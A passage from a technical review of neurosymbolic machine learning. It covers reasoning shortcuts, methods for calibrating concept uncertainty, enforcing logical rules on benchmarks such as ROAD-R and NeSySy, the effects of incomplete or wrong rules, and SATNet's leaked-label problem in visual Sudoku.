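In the fourth row, labels for the 4 and the 9 fix one even and one odd digit, which in theory removes all 35 shortcuts. The networks still learned the wrong digits. Counting shortcuts can't rule this out, because the theory describes the best possible solutions and gradient descent may never reach them. With the entropy penalty added, two of the three methods learned the right digits.

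Training with ten labelled images worked as well as these combinations, or much better in the case of the semantic loss. The labels alone do not explain the gain, because the scores were only 0.55, 0.42 and 0.39 when Andolfi and Giunchiglia first trained ordinary networks on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies. On Kandinsky patterns, a task with coloured geometric shapes, this preliminary training worked almost as well as prototypes, probably because images of the same shape or colour differ little.

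Prototypes work best when every concept has an example. On the same patterns, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 with examples for all the concepts, 0.65 with one concept's example missing and 0.42 with two missing. The system without prototypes scored 0.25.

Real driving scenes are much harder. With 126 annotated pictures from BDD-OIA, prototypes raised the concept score from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the improvement is uncertain and the concepts remain poor. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones on BDD-OIA because the set-ups differ. Concept collapse fell clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for digits but less so for a concept such as "obstacle", which covers things that look nothing alike.

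### Models that report their own ambiguity

If no practical remedy removes the shortcuts, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that reduce this overconfidence without concept annotations.

The first, bears (2024), trains several concept predictors instead of one. Each has to predict the labels well, and an extra penalty pushes the predictors towards different concepts. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the predictors agree. Five to ten predictors are enough in practice.

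The average can also express the belief that a picture shows either a pedestrian or a red light but not both, which a single predictor with independent outputs cannot.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one network, which starts with every concept hidden and reveals them step by step. In training, the network learns to fill in hidden concepts and labels, while a third loss term keeps it from settling on one combination of concepts too soon. The overview reports that these models match or improve on bears in how well their confidence reflects their accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

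Both methods reduce the effort of annotation, although neither can determine what the concepts should mean. Annotators can start with the concepts the system is least certain about, which in tests with BEARS worked better than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's confidence.

If a network has only swapped two concepts, the mistake is easy to repair even after training. A few annotated pictures would show that the "pedestrian" output responds to red lights, and the designer could rename the two outputs. Renaming cannot help if the network has merged the concepts, because it no longer distinguishes pedestrians from red lights.

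### What a shortcut damages

Marconato and colleagues accept that wrong concepts don't matter in applications that need only accurate and valid labels. A shortcut fits the labels as well as the intended concepts do. Systems such as DeepProbLog use the rule to derive the label from the concepts, so their output satisfies the rule whatever the concepts mean.

The accuracy is reliable only for combinations like those in training. For example, the MNIST-EvenOdd network that exchanges even and odd digits classifies 4 as 9 and 3 as 8. Given a picture of 4 and 3, a combination absent from its training data, it outputs a sum of 17 instead of 7.

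Other uses require the concepts themselves to be correct. A car with the swapped concepts stops correctly for a person on a crossing, but its explanation refers to a red light that is not there. Further training can also spread the error. If the designer adds stop signs and a rule that the car must stop for them, the network may classify stop signs as red lights, as it already does with pedestrians.

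Formal verification has the same problem, since the ambulance could drive through a crossing with people on it even if a proof about the "pedestrian" output were correct.

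## How much correct rules improve predictions

Reasoning shortcuts arise because the concepts are unlabelled. When every output has a label, researchers can use a test set to measure directly whether a correct rule improves the predictions. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *ROAD-R*, using 22 street videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a list of 41, which describe the object's type, action and location.

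The researchers wrote rules by hand, removed those that the others entailed, and kept only those that every label in the dataset obeyed. Of the 243 that remained, 214 prevent two labels from applying at once, such as a traffic light being both red and green. Most of the rest link an action to the things that can perform it, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. They do not include "pedestrians cross at crossings", because people often cross elsewhere. The researchers also dropped the rule that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once, because some incorrect annotations violated it.

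### What enforcement changed on ROAD-R

Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions, whatever score a label needed to count. All six sometimes labeled a traffic light as both red and green. However, many of the violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. One rule requires every box to have at least one label for what it is, and another requires at least one for where it is, unless it is a traffic light. A box with no labels therefore breaks exactly two rules, and about two violations was typical.

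Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a fuzzy penalty during training, a solver that corrected the final labels, or both. The table gives the mean average precision over the six detectors. The score is out of 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right boxes and labels and assigns them higher confidence than the wrong ones.

| Method | Average score | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 29.57 | no |
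| Łukasiewicz penalty | 30.25 | no |
| Solver, fewest labels changed | 29.30 | yes |
| Solver, weighted changes | 29.64 | yes |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted solver | 30.35 | yes |

The penalty improved the score without significantly reducing the number of violations. The solver removed every violation but hardly improved the score, and changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors worse. The weighted version avoids making them worse by giving more weight to keeping a label when the detector is confident about it and usually gets that label right.

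The best system combined both methods and scored 31.81, against 30.78 for the same detector alone. Even this one-point gain is slightly overstated, because Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of several penalty weights and thresholds.

### Synthetic tasks with adjustable rules

ROAD-R has one fixed set of rules, most of them very simple. Buleshnyi and colleagues wanted to vary the rules systematically, so they built NeSySy, a program that generates a formula and a dataset that obeys it.

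For yes-or-no outputs, NeSySy first picks a random assignment that the finished formula must allow. It then draws clauses, each joining three randomly chosen variables, some of them negated, with "or". It discards any clause that the chosen assignment violates, so the formula always has at least one solution. The ratio of clauses to variables controls how tight the rules are. The main experiments used 15 output variables, so a ratio of 2 meant 30 clauses. Each clause excludes one assignment in eight, which leaves roughly 2% of the 32,768 assignments at a ratio of 2 and about 0.1% at a ratio of 4.

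NeSySy creates the data with a neural network that maps ten input numbers to the 15 outputs. The network is trained to produce varied outputs that come close to obeying the formula. A solver then changes any output that still breaks the formula to the nearest permitted one. NeSySy can instead discard these outputs, which makes the task much easier. With generating networks of the same size, an ordinary learner got 91% of whole outputs right when NeSySy discarded the rule-breaking outputs and 71% when it repaired them.

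Tighter rules do not always make a task harder. The ordinary learner did worst at a ratio of about 2. Looser rules barely affect the data, while tighter ones leave few answers to choose from. A set of 3,000 samples contained about 75 different outputs at a ratio of 2, but only about 15 at a ratio of 4. When different regions of the input space had different rules, tasks became steadily harder as the rules tightened.

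The baseline was a network that predicts each output separately. Buleshnyi and colleagues added either a CCN+ layer, which adjusts the outputs one at a time, or a solver that finds the nearest permitted answer. They also tested a sequential model that was not given the rules. It predicts the outputs in a fixed order, using the baseline's probabilities and the values it has already chosen. The table shows the percentage-point gain over the baseline in how often all outputs are correct, followed by violation rates.

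| Ratio | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model | Violations, baseline | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Solver repair can only improve a prediction that breaks a rule. At a ratio of 2, about one prediction in ten broke a rule, and repair corrected roughly a third of those. The sequential model can also avoid wrong answers that obey the rules, because it learns which outputs tend to occur together. If two outputs are never both true in the training data, choosing the first makes the second improbable, even if no written rule forbids the pair.

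The sequential model rarely violates the constraints, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy them, even where the test found no violations. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair, which would guarantee that it does, but they did not test the combination.

CCN+ did much worse here than in its original study, where it beat ordinary networks on real datasets. Its gain at a ratio of 2 was only slightly larger than the standard error of 0.8 points. The comparison may also favour solver repair, since the same operation produced many of the correct answers in the data.

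The results were similar for numerical outputs with rules about permitted ranges. Solver repair reduced the average error by 3% to 5%. A layer that moves each number in turn to the nearest permitted value increased the error by 38% at a ratio of 2, and its preparation step timed out at higher ratios.

### When the rule supplies the supervision

NeSySy can also hide the outputs and label each example only by whether its outputs satisfy the formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues used such tasks to compare DeepProbLog, which was given the formula, with a network of the same design that predicted the label directly.

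DeepProbLog and the direct network did about equally well when the formula was very loose or very tight, and DeepProbLog did better in between. A very loose formula is true of almost every output and a very tight one of almost none, so knowing the formula adds little. Making the hidden outputs a more complicated function of the inputs hurt the direct network but barely affected DeepProbLog. Adding layers to the learner narrowed the gap until the two were comparable. With 30,000 examples, a larger network could apparently learn the label without the formula, although it still had no outputs for the hidden variables.

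These results come from artificial data, with small networks and few systems. Buleshnyi and colleagues fixed most settings in advance, have no theory to explain the patterns, and did not test constraint losses such as the semantic loss.

### Constraint losses on 18 tasks

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the same underlying network with and without the semantic loss on 18 tasks, using correct rules. They also trained semantic probabilistic layers, which guarantee that predictions obey the rules. The table shows seven of the tasks. The last two columns give the share of predictions that obeyed the rules.

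| Task | F1, no rules | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer | Obeyed, no rules | Obeyed, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 6% | 88% |
| Sudoku | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11% | 23% |
| ROAD-R | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 65% | 81% |
| Warcraft routes | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 86% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 63% | 70% |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 90% | 92% |
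| Digit addition | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99% | 99% |

Across all 18 tasks, the semantic loss raised the share of predictions that obeyed the rules by an average of about nine percentage points, but more than half of that came from the sushi rankings. F1 rose by less than 0.01 on average. It rose most on Sudoku, where few combinations of outputs are valid, although results there varied considerably between runs.

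The layer's effect on F1 was larger but less predictable. It raised F1 by 0.13 on sushi and lowered it by 0.17 on CIFAR-100. When Bortolotti and colleagues rewrote the rules in logically equivalent forms, F1 stayed about the same on most tasks, but it fell by 0.08 or 0.09 on CIFAR-100 and, in one set of runs, by 0.23 to 0.49 on Sudoku. The layer also uses a different final stage from the other two networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

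### Rules and the amount of data

The 2018 experiments with the semantic loss suggested that a rule matters most when labels are scarce. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) repeated the ROAD-R experiment with one of the six detectors, varying how much of the labelled data they used. The table gives the same kind of score as before.

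| Penalty | 10% of labels | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

With 20% of the labels, the Gödel penalty raised the detector's score by almost four points, close to its score with 50% of the labels and no rules. The same penalty lowered the score when the detector had all the labels. The product penalty made almost no difference with any amount of labeled data, so the effect of the rules depended on the choice of fuzzy logic as well as the amount of data.

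Rules can also make unlabelled video useful for training, because a program can check whether a prediction breaks them without knowing the right answer. Stoian and colleagues trained a detector on 10% of the data with labels and another 10% without, adding the penalty only after an initial period of ordinary training. With the product penalty, the detector scored 27.24, slightly higher than a detector trained without rules on the full 20% with labels.

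In the NeSySy experiments, solver repair followed a similar pattern at a ratio of 2. The figures are again percentage-point gains over the baseline.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The sequential model's advantage also shrank with more data, although it used no rules. Part of the decline for solver repair is therefore probably due to the baseline improving with more data, which leaves less room for improvement. The sequential model, which is more expressive, outperformed solver repair at every training set size, even when data were scarce, though its result with 80 examples is uncertain by more than three points.

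The benefit also depends on how much of the task the rule covers. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compared neural and neurosymbolic systems on two tasks involving digits. When adding digits, the neurosymbolic system exceeded 90% accuracy with 5% of the training data, while the neural one needed 25%. When counting how many digits were a 3 or a 4, both systems exceeded 90% accuracy with little data.

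Sudoku is an extreme case because its rules and the given digits determine the whole solution. *Position* (2026), which argues for building symbolic solvers into neural systems, compares NeurASP, which was given the rules and needed 25 training examples, with RRN, a network that had to learn the rules and needed 216,000. The two systems faced different learning problems, so the ratio indicates how much data it takes to learn Sudoku from examples and is little evidence of how much a typical rule helps.

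Adding rules does not always improve predictions when labels are scarce. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) tested a penalty based on typical examples of each class, not on expert logic. The penalty's effect ranged from a gain of 8.8 percentage points on one dataset to a loss of 0.6 on another, and did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer.

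Writing rules takes little work compared with labelling data. Giunchiglia and colleagues considered the work of writing 243 rules negligible next to annotating 22 videos. Enforcing the rules can take substantial computation, however. The usual way of calculating a fuzzy penalty stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label. Stoian and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 100 gibibytes of memory on ROAD-R. Most rules mention only a few labels, so they processed one label at a time and updated only the rules that contain it, which kept memory use below 25 gibibytes. On a larger collection of driving videos, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) reports that enforcing the rules through the loss made training about 2.75 times slower.

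## Incomplete and wrong rules

A formula can misdescribe a task by permitting combinations of outputs that never occur (an incomplete rule) or by forbidding combinations that do occur (a wrong rule). Bortolotti and colleagues call the first error "permissive" and the second "strict", and they call a formula that makes both "incomparable".

If the designer of the driving rule forgets the clause "a red light means stop", the rule is incomplete, because it lets the car drive through a red light whenever nobody is crossing. If the designer keeps the full rule, but 5% of the frames show an emergency in which the car correctly passes a red light, the rule is wrong.

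### What an incomplete rule leaves open

When every output has a label, an incomplete rule helps less than the full rule but never excludes the correct answer. With outputs of 0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop", the full rule holds with probability 0.332, giving a semantic loss of 1.10. Without the red-light clause, the probability rises to 0.836 and the loss falls to 0.18. The slope that pushes "stop" upwards falls from 0.84 to 0.12. The labels can make up for this because no car in the training frames drives through a red light, so the network can learn the missing clause from them.

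Distant supervision has no such backup, because the rule is the only link between the label and the concepts. Under the full rule, a picture labelled "go" must have no pedestrian and no red light. Without the red-light clause, it could also have a red light. This doubles the number of ways to remap the concepts without contradicting a label, from 27 to 54. One of the new remappings reports a red light and no pedestrian for every picture, so a network could satisfy the rule and fit every label while ignoring the picture.

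### The accuracy ceiling

In the emergency frames, the correct output is no pedestrian, a red light and "go". A hard layer cannot produce that combination, so it gets at least one value wrong in each of these frames. The system therefore cannot get the whole output right in more than 95% of frames, however good the network is. Adding the layer to a network that reached 97% on its own would lower its accuracy.

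The ceiling applies to the whole output. If only the action counts, the system can still output "go" by predicting that there is no red light.

The violation rate does not reveal this problem, because it is measured against the same wrong rule. The hard system has a rate of zero, while a network that is right in every frame has a rate of 5%. Training through a semantic probabilistic layer can also fail, because the layer gives forbidden answers a probability of zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so a single emergency frame, where the rule forbids the correct answer, makes the loss infinite.

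### The compromise under a soft penalty

A semantic loss allows the network to break the rule at a price. Suppose the network is certain that an emergency frame shows a red light and no pedestrian, and let q be the probability it gives to "go". The label is "go", so the cross-entropy is −log q. The rule holds only if the car stops, which has probability 1 − q, so the semantic loss is −log(1 − q). With a weight of w on the semantic loss, the total is

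L(q) = −log q − w log(1 − q)

Its slope is −1/q + w/(1 − q). Setting this to zero gives 1 − q = wq, and therefore

q = 1/(1 + w)

The slope is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is the minimum. At w = 0.5, the best probability for "go" is 0.67. The network still chooses the right action, but with much less confidence than it should. At w = 1, the probability is 0.5, which is a tie, and at any higher weight the network chooses "stop".

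Adding emergency frames does not change this value, because each one adds both losses in the same proportion. The calculation also assumes that the network can distinguish emergencies from ordinary frames. If it cannot distinguish the frames in a group, and "go" is correct in a share f of them, the best probability for "go" is f/(1 + w). At w = 0.5, the network chooses "go" only if it is correct in more than three quarters of those frames.

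If training can also change "red light", a second solution has the same total loss. The network keeps "go" at 1 and lowers "red light" to 1/(1 + w), so the error is in the concept instead of the action.

### Wrong rules and hidden concepts

Under distant supervision, a wrong rule can make a network learn the wrong concepts while still predicting the right labels. For example, if the rule forbids going on red even in an emergency, the only reading allowed for an emergency frame labelled "go" is one without a red light, so the network learns to overlook red lights in emergencies. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related "program pitfall", in which the supplied program leads the network to hallucinate symbols.

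*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reports a benchmark that supplies a rule some training examples break. Each input consists of three images of binary digits, and the label is true if the first two are both 1 or the third is 0. The rule permits only 001, 010 and 000. If an example shows 111, its label is true, but the rule leaves only 010 and 000 as readings consistent with that label.

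DeepProbLog, which did not use the extra rule, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the digits, while a system that enforced the rule as a hard constraint scored 0.52. Both got more than 99.8% of the labels right, so label accuracy did not reveal the lower score on the digits. Song and Hoehndorf's system treated the rule as a soft preference and also scored 0.78, no better than DeepProbLog without the rule. The two higher scores varied by at least 0.2 between runs, while the score with the hard constraint hardly varied.

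### Experiments with damaged rules

Researchers have rarely damaged rules on purpose, and the broadest evidence comes from accidental errors. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models translate descriptions of their 18 tasks into formulas, then trained networks with those formulas. The table shows five of the faulty ones. The third column compares how many outputs each faulty formula and the correct formula permit. "Layer" refers to the semantic probabilistic layer, whose F1 is compared with that of the same layer using the correct formula. The last two columns compare the semantic loss with training without rules.

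| Task | Error | Outputs permitted | F1, layer | F1, semantic loss | Predictions obeying the correct rules, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | incomplete | 19 times as many | −0.07 | −0.01 | +2 points |
| Kandinsky patterns | wrong | 2% | −0.36 | −0.09 | −31 points |
| chx, with nine concepts | wrong | 94% | −0.27 | −0.21 | −17 points |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 3.4 times as many | −0.55 | −0.20 | −22 points |
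| ROAD-R | both | 7.8 times as many | −0.28 | −0.01 | −28 points |

The incomplete formula did little harm. On CIFAR-10, formulas equivalent to the correct one also lost 0.06 or 0.07 with the layer, so permitting 19 times as many outputs caused no further drop. The incomplete formula also helped less, raising the share of predictions that obeyed the rules by two points, compared with five for the correct formula.

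Wrong formulas were much more harmful, but the number of outputs they excluded did not reliably predict the damage. Two other formulas that kept 2% of the permitted outputs on the Kandinsky task reduced the layer's F1 by 0.26 and 0.11. On chx, excluding only 6% of the permitted outputs cut F1 from 0.54 to 0.26, probably because those outputs were common in the data. With the wrong formulas in the second and third rows, every prediction from the layer still obeyed the correct rules, because a purely wrong formula permits only outputs that the correct one also permits.

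The semantic loss was usually harmed less than the layer, because the labels could counteract it. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that when a formula excludes labels in the training data, the network can fail to satisfy either the formula or the labels. They used a weight of 1 throughout, the value at which the calculation above gives a tie.

The finding that incomplete formulas are harmless has two limits. On the Warcraft maps, two formulas that each permitted 1.75 times too many outputs changed F1 by +0.07 and −0.16 with the semantic loss, the latter with a standard deviation of 0.20. The experiments also excluded many of the least complete formulas because they failed to mention some variables. One formula for multiplying digits did not mention 45 impossible products, such as 11 and 13, that it should have ruled out.

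Song and Hoehndorf deliberately removed rules in the digit-addition task, with labels only for the sums. They had arranged the digits in a fixed order and gave the system a rule describing it, because the sum alone doesn't determine which digit is on the left. With all the rules, the concept F1 was 0.498. Without the ordering rule it was 0.260, and without a further rule about odd and even digits it was 0.211, about the same as with no extra rules (0.222). The score on the sums stayed at about 0.99. Under distant supervision, a missing rule can therefore roughly halve the concept F1 without affecting the score on the labels, although this rule was designed to settle the ambiguity that the sums leave.

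Deleting rules at random lowered the concept score gradually. Adding a false rule that favoured a shortcut pulled the concepts towards that shortcut, and the effect grew with the rule's weight.

Two studies of other kinds of knowledge support the same conclusion. *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Multi-Head Knowledge Attention* (2020) gave a language model rules as text but did not enforce them. Removing the relevant rules lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while removing rules at random made almost no difference. *NIR* (2026) kept only 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts and compared a symbolic reasoner with neural networks that retrieve the objects matching a description. On several knowledge bases, some of the networks matched or beat the reasoner once facts were missing. The network that followed the reasoner most closely also lost accuracy in much the same way as the reasoner.

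### Giving rules weights

One remedy is to penalize violations of a rule instead of forbidding them, with larger penalties for more reliable rules. In Markov logic networks, an older family of probabilistic models, breaking a rule with weight w makes an assignment eʷ times less probable, other things being equal. A weight of 2.94 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which suits a rule with exceptions in one case out of 20. Probabilistic soft logic uses truth values between 0 and 1 and a penalty proportional to how far a rule is from being fully satisfied. If "red light" has a value of 0.9 and "stop" has a value of 0.3, the rule "a red light means stop" falls short by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.6 times the rule's weight. Neural versions such as NeuPSL take the truth values from a network and use the same penalties to train it.

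Song and Hoehndorf proved that soft rule weights limit how much errors in the rules can change the output probabilities. Each rule that an assignment breaks multiplies its unnormalized probability by e^(−βλ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the overall strength of the rules. If errors in the rules change an assignment's total penalty by at most ε, the logarithm of its probability changes by at most 2βε. With β = 1 and ε = 0.5, no probability changes by more than a factor of e, or about 2.7. Under hard enforcement, a single wrong rule that excludes a real case makes the divergence from the correct distribution infinite and removes the gradient. But their weights are fixed in advance, and they note that fixed weights cannot identify which rules are unreliable.

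*Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) describes KENN (knowledge enhanced neural networks), which learns a weight for each clause from data. KENN adds a final layer that adjusts the network's outputs to fit each clause better. The layer works on the log-odds of the outputs. It divides an adjustment equal to the clause's weight among the parts of the clause, giving most of it to the part that is already closest to true. For example, if the clause "no red light, or stop" has a weight of 2, the layer raises "stop" from 0.30 to 0.68 and lowers "red light" from 0.90 to 0.86. If the labels keep contradicting the clause, training can reduce its weight to zero, and the clause then has no effect on the outputs.

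This requires labelled examples that show the rule failing. KENN also learns a single weight per clause and applies it to all inputs. A clause that is right in 95% of frames is still useful, so its weight w will probably stay above zero, and the network has to learn to give "go" enough confidence in emergencies to overcome the adjustment. The network can do this because the adjustment is never larger than w, but the same limit means that KENN cannot guarantee that a correct rule holds.

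A rule's weight can reflect how useful the rule is rather than how true it is. *COLEP* (2024), which combines weighted rules with prediction sets, recommends a low weight for rules that do little to distinguish one class from another. If every traffic sign were octagonal, the rule that stop signs are octagonal would be true but useless. In its experiments, all the rules had a weight of 1.5, chosen by trying several values.

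### Writing the exception into the rule

If the designer knows about the exception, the rule can include it:

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency))

In an emergency, the car may pass a red light when the road is clear, but it must still stop for pedestrians. This exception removes the limit imposed by the stricter rule while keeping hard enforcement. However, someone must foresee the exception, and the network must be able to recognise emergencies.

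A designer who suspects exceptions exist but cannot list them might replace "emergency" with a general symbol, "exception". If nothing determines when "exception" is true, the system can set it to true at every red light, so the wrong rule has become an incomplete one. Adding a penalty whenever "exception" is true restores some of the incentive to stop, which amounts to giving the clause a weight.

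Leaving out a doubtful clause, as in ROAD-R, is simpler and has the same effect. Bortolotti and colleagues' results favour this choice when the outputs have labels. When only the final answers have labels, the missing clause may be the one needed to distinguish the concepts.

### Declining to answer

A system can also ask for help when the network's output conflicts with the rule. Suppose a network trained without the rule receives an emergency frame and assigns probability 0.95 to "red light", 0.05 to "stop" and zero to "pedestrian". The probability that the rule holds is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The system could hand over any frame in which this probability is below one half. If it flagged exactly the emergency frames, it could still be right in all of the remaining 95%.

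This works only if the network's probabilities are trustworthy. A network trained through a semantic probabilistic layer is unsuitable, because its loss does not depend on how much probability the network assigns to forbidden outputs. The conflict also does not show whether the rule or the network is wrong, so a moving car needs a safe fallback action while it waits for an answer.

Kilicdere and colleagues make the network's uncertainty easier to detect. Their image classifier can assign belief to a set of labels, such as "maple or oak", without dividing it between them, and belief in a very large set indicates ignorance. On iNaturalist, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.034 to about 0.009. The sets represent uncertainty about the image, but the system has no way to represent uncertainty about the rule that maples are trees.

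### Revising the rule from data

A more ambitious remedy uses the network's predictions to correct the formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022) describes NSIL, a system that alternates between training a network and revising a set of rules. In one example, the current rules for adding two digits are wrong. They allow the pairs 0 and 4, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3 for the label 3, and the system gets only 5% of the examples with that label right. The network predicts 1 and 2 with 75% confidence and never predicts the other two pairs.

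NSIL turns this into weighted examples for the program that learns the rules. It gives a weight of 75 to the requirement that 1 and 2 produce 3. It also divides the 95% error rate equally among the three pairs and subtracts the network's confidence in each pair from that pair's share. This gives a weight of about 32 to the requirement that 0 and 4 not produce 3, and the same weight to the requirement that 2 and 3 not produce 3. For 1 and 2, the result is negative, so NSIL sets the weight to zero. The next set of rules should therefore keep the correct pair and drop the other two.

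The method depends on the network recognising some digits correctly even after training under the wrong rules. If the network has adapted its concepts to fit those rules, its confident predictions will support them. The labels must also be reasonably clean. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) tested whether a system could identify the operation that produced its labels. Performance remained stable as the researchers corrupted more of the labels, then fell sharply at a noise level between 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication.

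A simpler check is to count how often labelled data break the rule. If 5% of frames are exceptions, a random sample of 59 frames has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only one frame in a thousand is an exception, the sample needs about 3,000 frames for the same chance. A violation may also come from a wrong label, as some did in ROAD-R.

### Rules that change after training

A rule can be right during training and become wrong later, for example when a new traffic law allows emergency vehicles to pass red lights. How easily a system can adapt depends on where the rule is stored. A solver that repairs outputs can use the new rule immediately, but a layer based on a circuit needs the new rule compiled first. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the old rule needs further training because that rule is stored in its weights.

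Replacing the formula is safer when the new rule is stricter than the old one, because the layer only removes some outputs and the network's ranking of the rest still applies. A looser rule permits outputs that were never correct answers in training. A semantic probabilistic layer trained under the old rule learned to rank only the outputs that rule permitted, so its probability for "red light and go" may be meaningless.

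The concepts must also mean what their names suggest, as Marconato and colleagues showed with the ambulance that drives at a pedestrian. Chiatti and colleagues distinguish systems that treat knowledge as fixed from those that revise it as they learn, and describe continual learning as a setting in which the knowledge evolves. Experiments on enforced constraints almost always use the same formula in training and testing, so there is little evidence about how well any of these methods handle a change in the formula.

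### Missing symbols

None of these remedies can express an exception whose symbol is missing. Without a symbol for "emergency", the designer must either keep the clause "a red light means stop", which is wrong in 5% of frames, or remove it and lose the constraint at every red light. An intermediate weight on the clause would still apply equally to emergencies and ordinary red lights.

The network may be able to detect the difference even though the formula cannot express it. If "stop" is a separate output, the network can learn from the labels to lower that output when an ambulance is in view. A system that derives the action from the concepts alone cannot make this adjustment, so it must either give the wrong action or output a wrong value for a concept.

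Tests of knowledge acquisition usually avoid this problem by supplying the vocabulary. Bortolotti and colleagues, for example, gave their language models every variable and its meaning. When the task descriptions were less detailed, all three models they tested on BDD-OIA still left five or six of the 25 variables out of their formulas.

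## Learning the rules from data

When nobody can write the rules, a system has to learn them from examples. If the examples consist of symbols, the task is to search for a formula that fits them. Images make this much harder because the system has to work out both what they show and what the rules are, and each depends on the other. Sudoku is the usual test. In the symbolic version, each example is a partly filled grid of numbers with its solution. The visual version replaces each given number with a picture of a handwritten digit.

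### SATNet

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduces a network layer that learns logical clauses from data and, like a maximum satisfiability solver, satisfies as many of them as it can.

A row of numbers can represent a clause, with 1 for each variable that appears without negation, −1 for each negated variable and 0 for each variable that doesn't appear. In the driving example, the clause "no red light, or stop" has −1 for "red light", 1 for "stop" and 0 for "pedestrian". SATNet allows any real number in these positions, so training can adjust the numbers like other weights.

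1. It turns each known value into a direction in space. One fixed direction means "true", and the angle to it gives the probability. An angle of 0 degrees means certainly true and 180 degrees means certainly false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to 18 degrees.
2. It gives each unknown variable a random direction, then turns these one at a time to the position that best fits the clauses, until they stop moving.
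3. It converts the final angles back into probabilities.

If the clause above is the only one and the probability of a red light is 0.9, the direction for "stop" settles halfway between the directions for "red light" and "true". It is then 9 degrees from "true", which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If there is certainly no red light, the two pulls on "stop" cancel out and the clause correctly leaves "stop" undecided.

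The user chooses the maximum number of clauses and the number of auxiliary variables, which don't represent anything in the data but make it possible to express a complicated rule with fewer clauses. For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues used 729 variables (nine possible digits for each of 81 cells), 300 auxiliary variables and 600 clauses. They trained the system on 9,000 puzzles and compared it with convolutional networks, one of which also received a list of the empty cells. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test puzzles that each system solved completely.

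| Version | Convolutional network | Same, with empty cells marked | SATNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 0.04 | 15.1 | 98.3 |
| Symbolic, positions scrambled | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Visual | 0 | 0.1 | 63.2 |

Scrambling the positions the same way in every puzzle hides the grid's layout but preserves the logical relations, so SATNet's success did not depend on the layout. The visual result also looked close to the best possible. The digit classifier was of a type that gets 99.2% of digits right, and puzzles had 36.2 given digits on average, so it would read all the given digits in a puzzle correctly about 75% of the time.

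### The leaked labels

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the visual result depended on leaked labels. The training loss covered the whole solved grid, including the cells that were already filled in. In the symbolic version this makes no difference, because SATNet passes the given numbers through unchanged and their loss is always zero. In the visual version, the given numbers come from the digit classifier, so the loss gave the classifier the correct label for every picture.

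When Chang and colleagues removed the cells with leaked labels from the loss, the system solved none of the visual puzzles, even in the training set. Its accuracy on symbolic puzzles stayed at 97.6%. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs of the visual version failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the classifier learned the digits before the layer began to solve puzzles.

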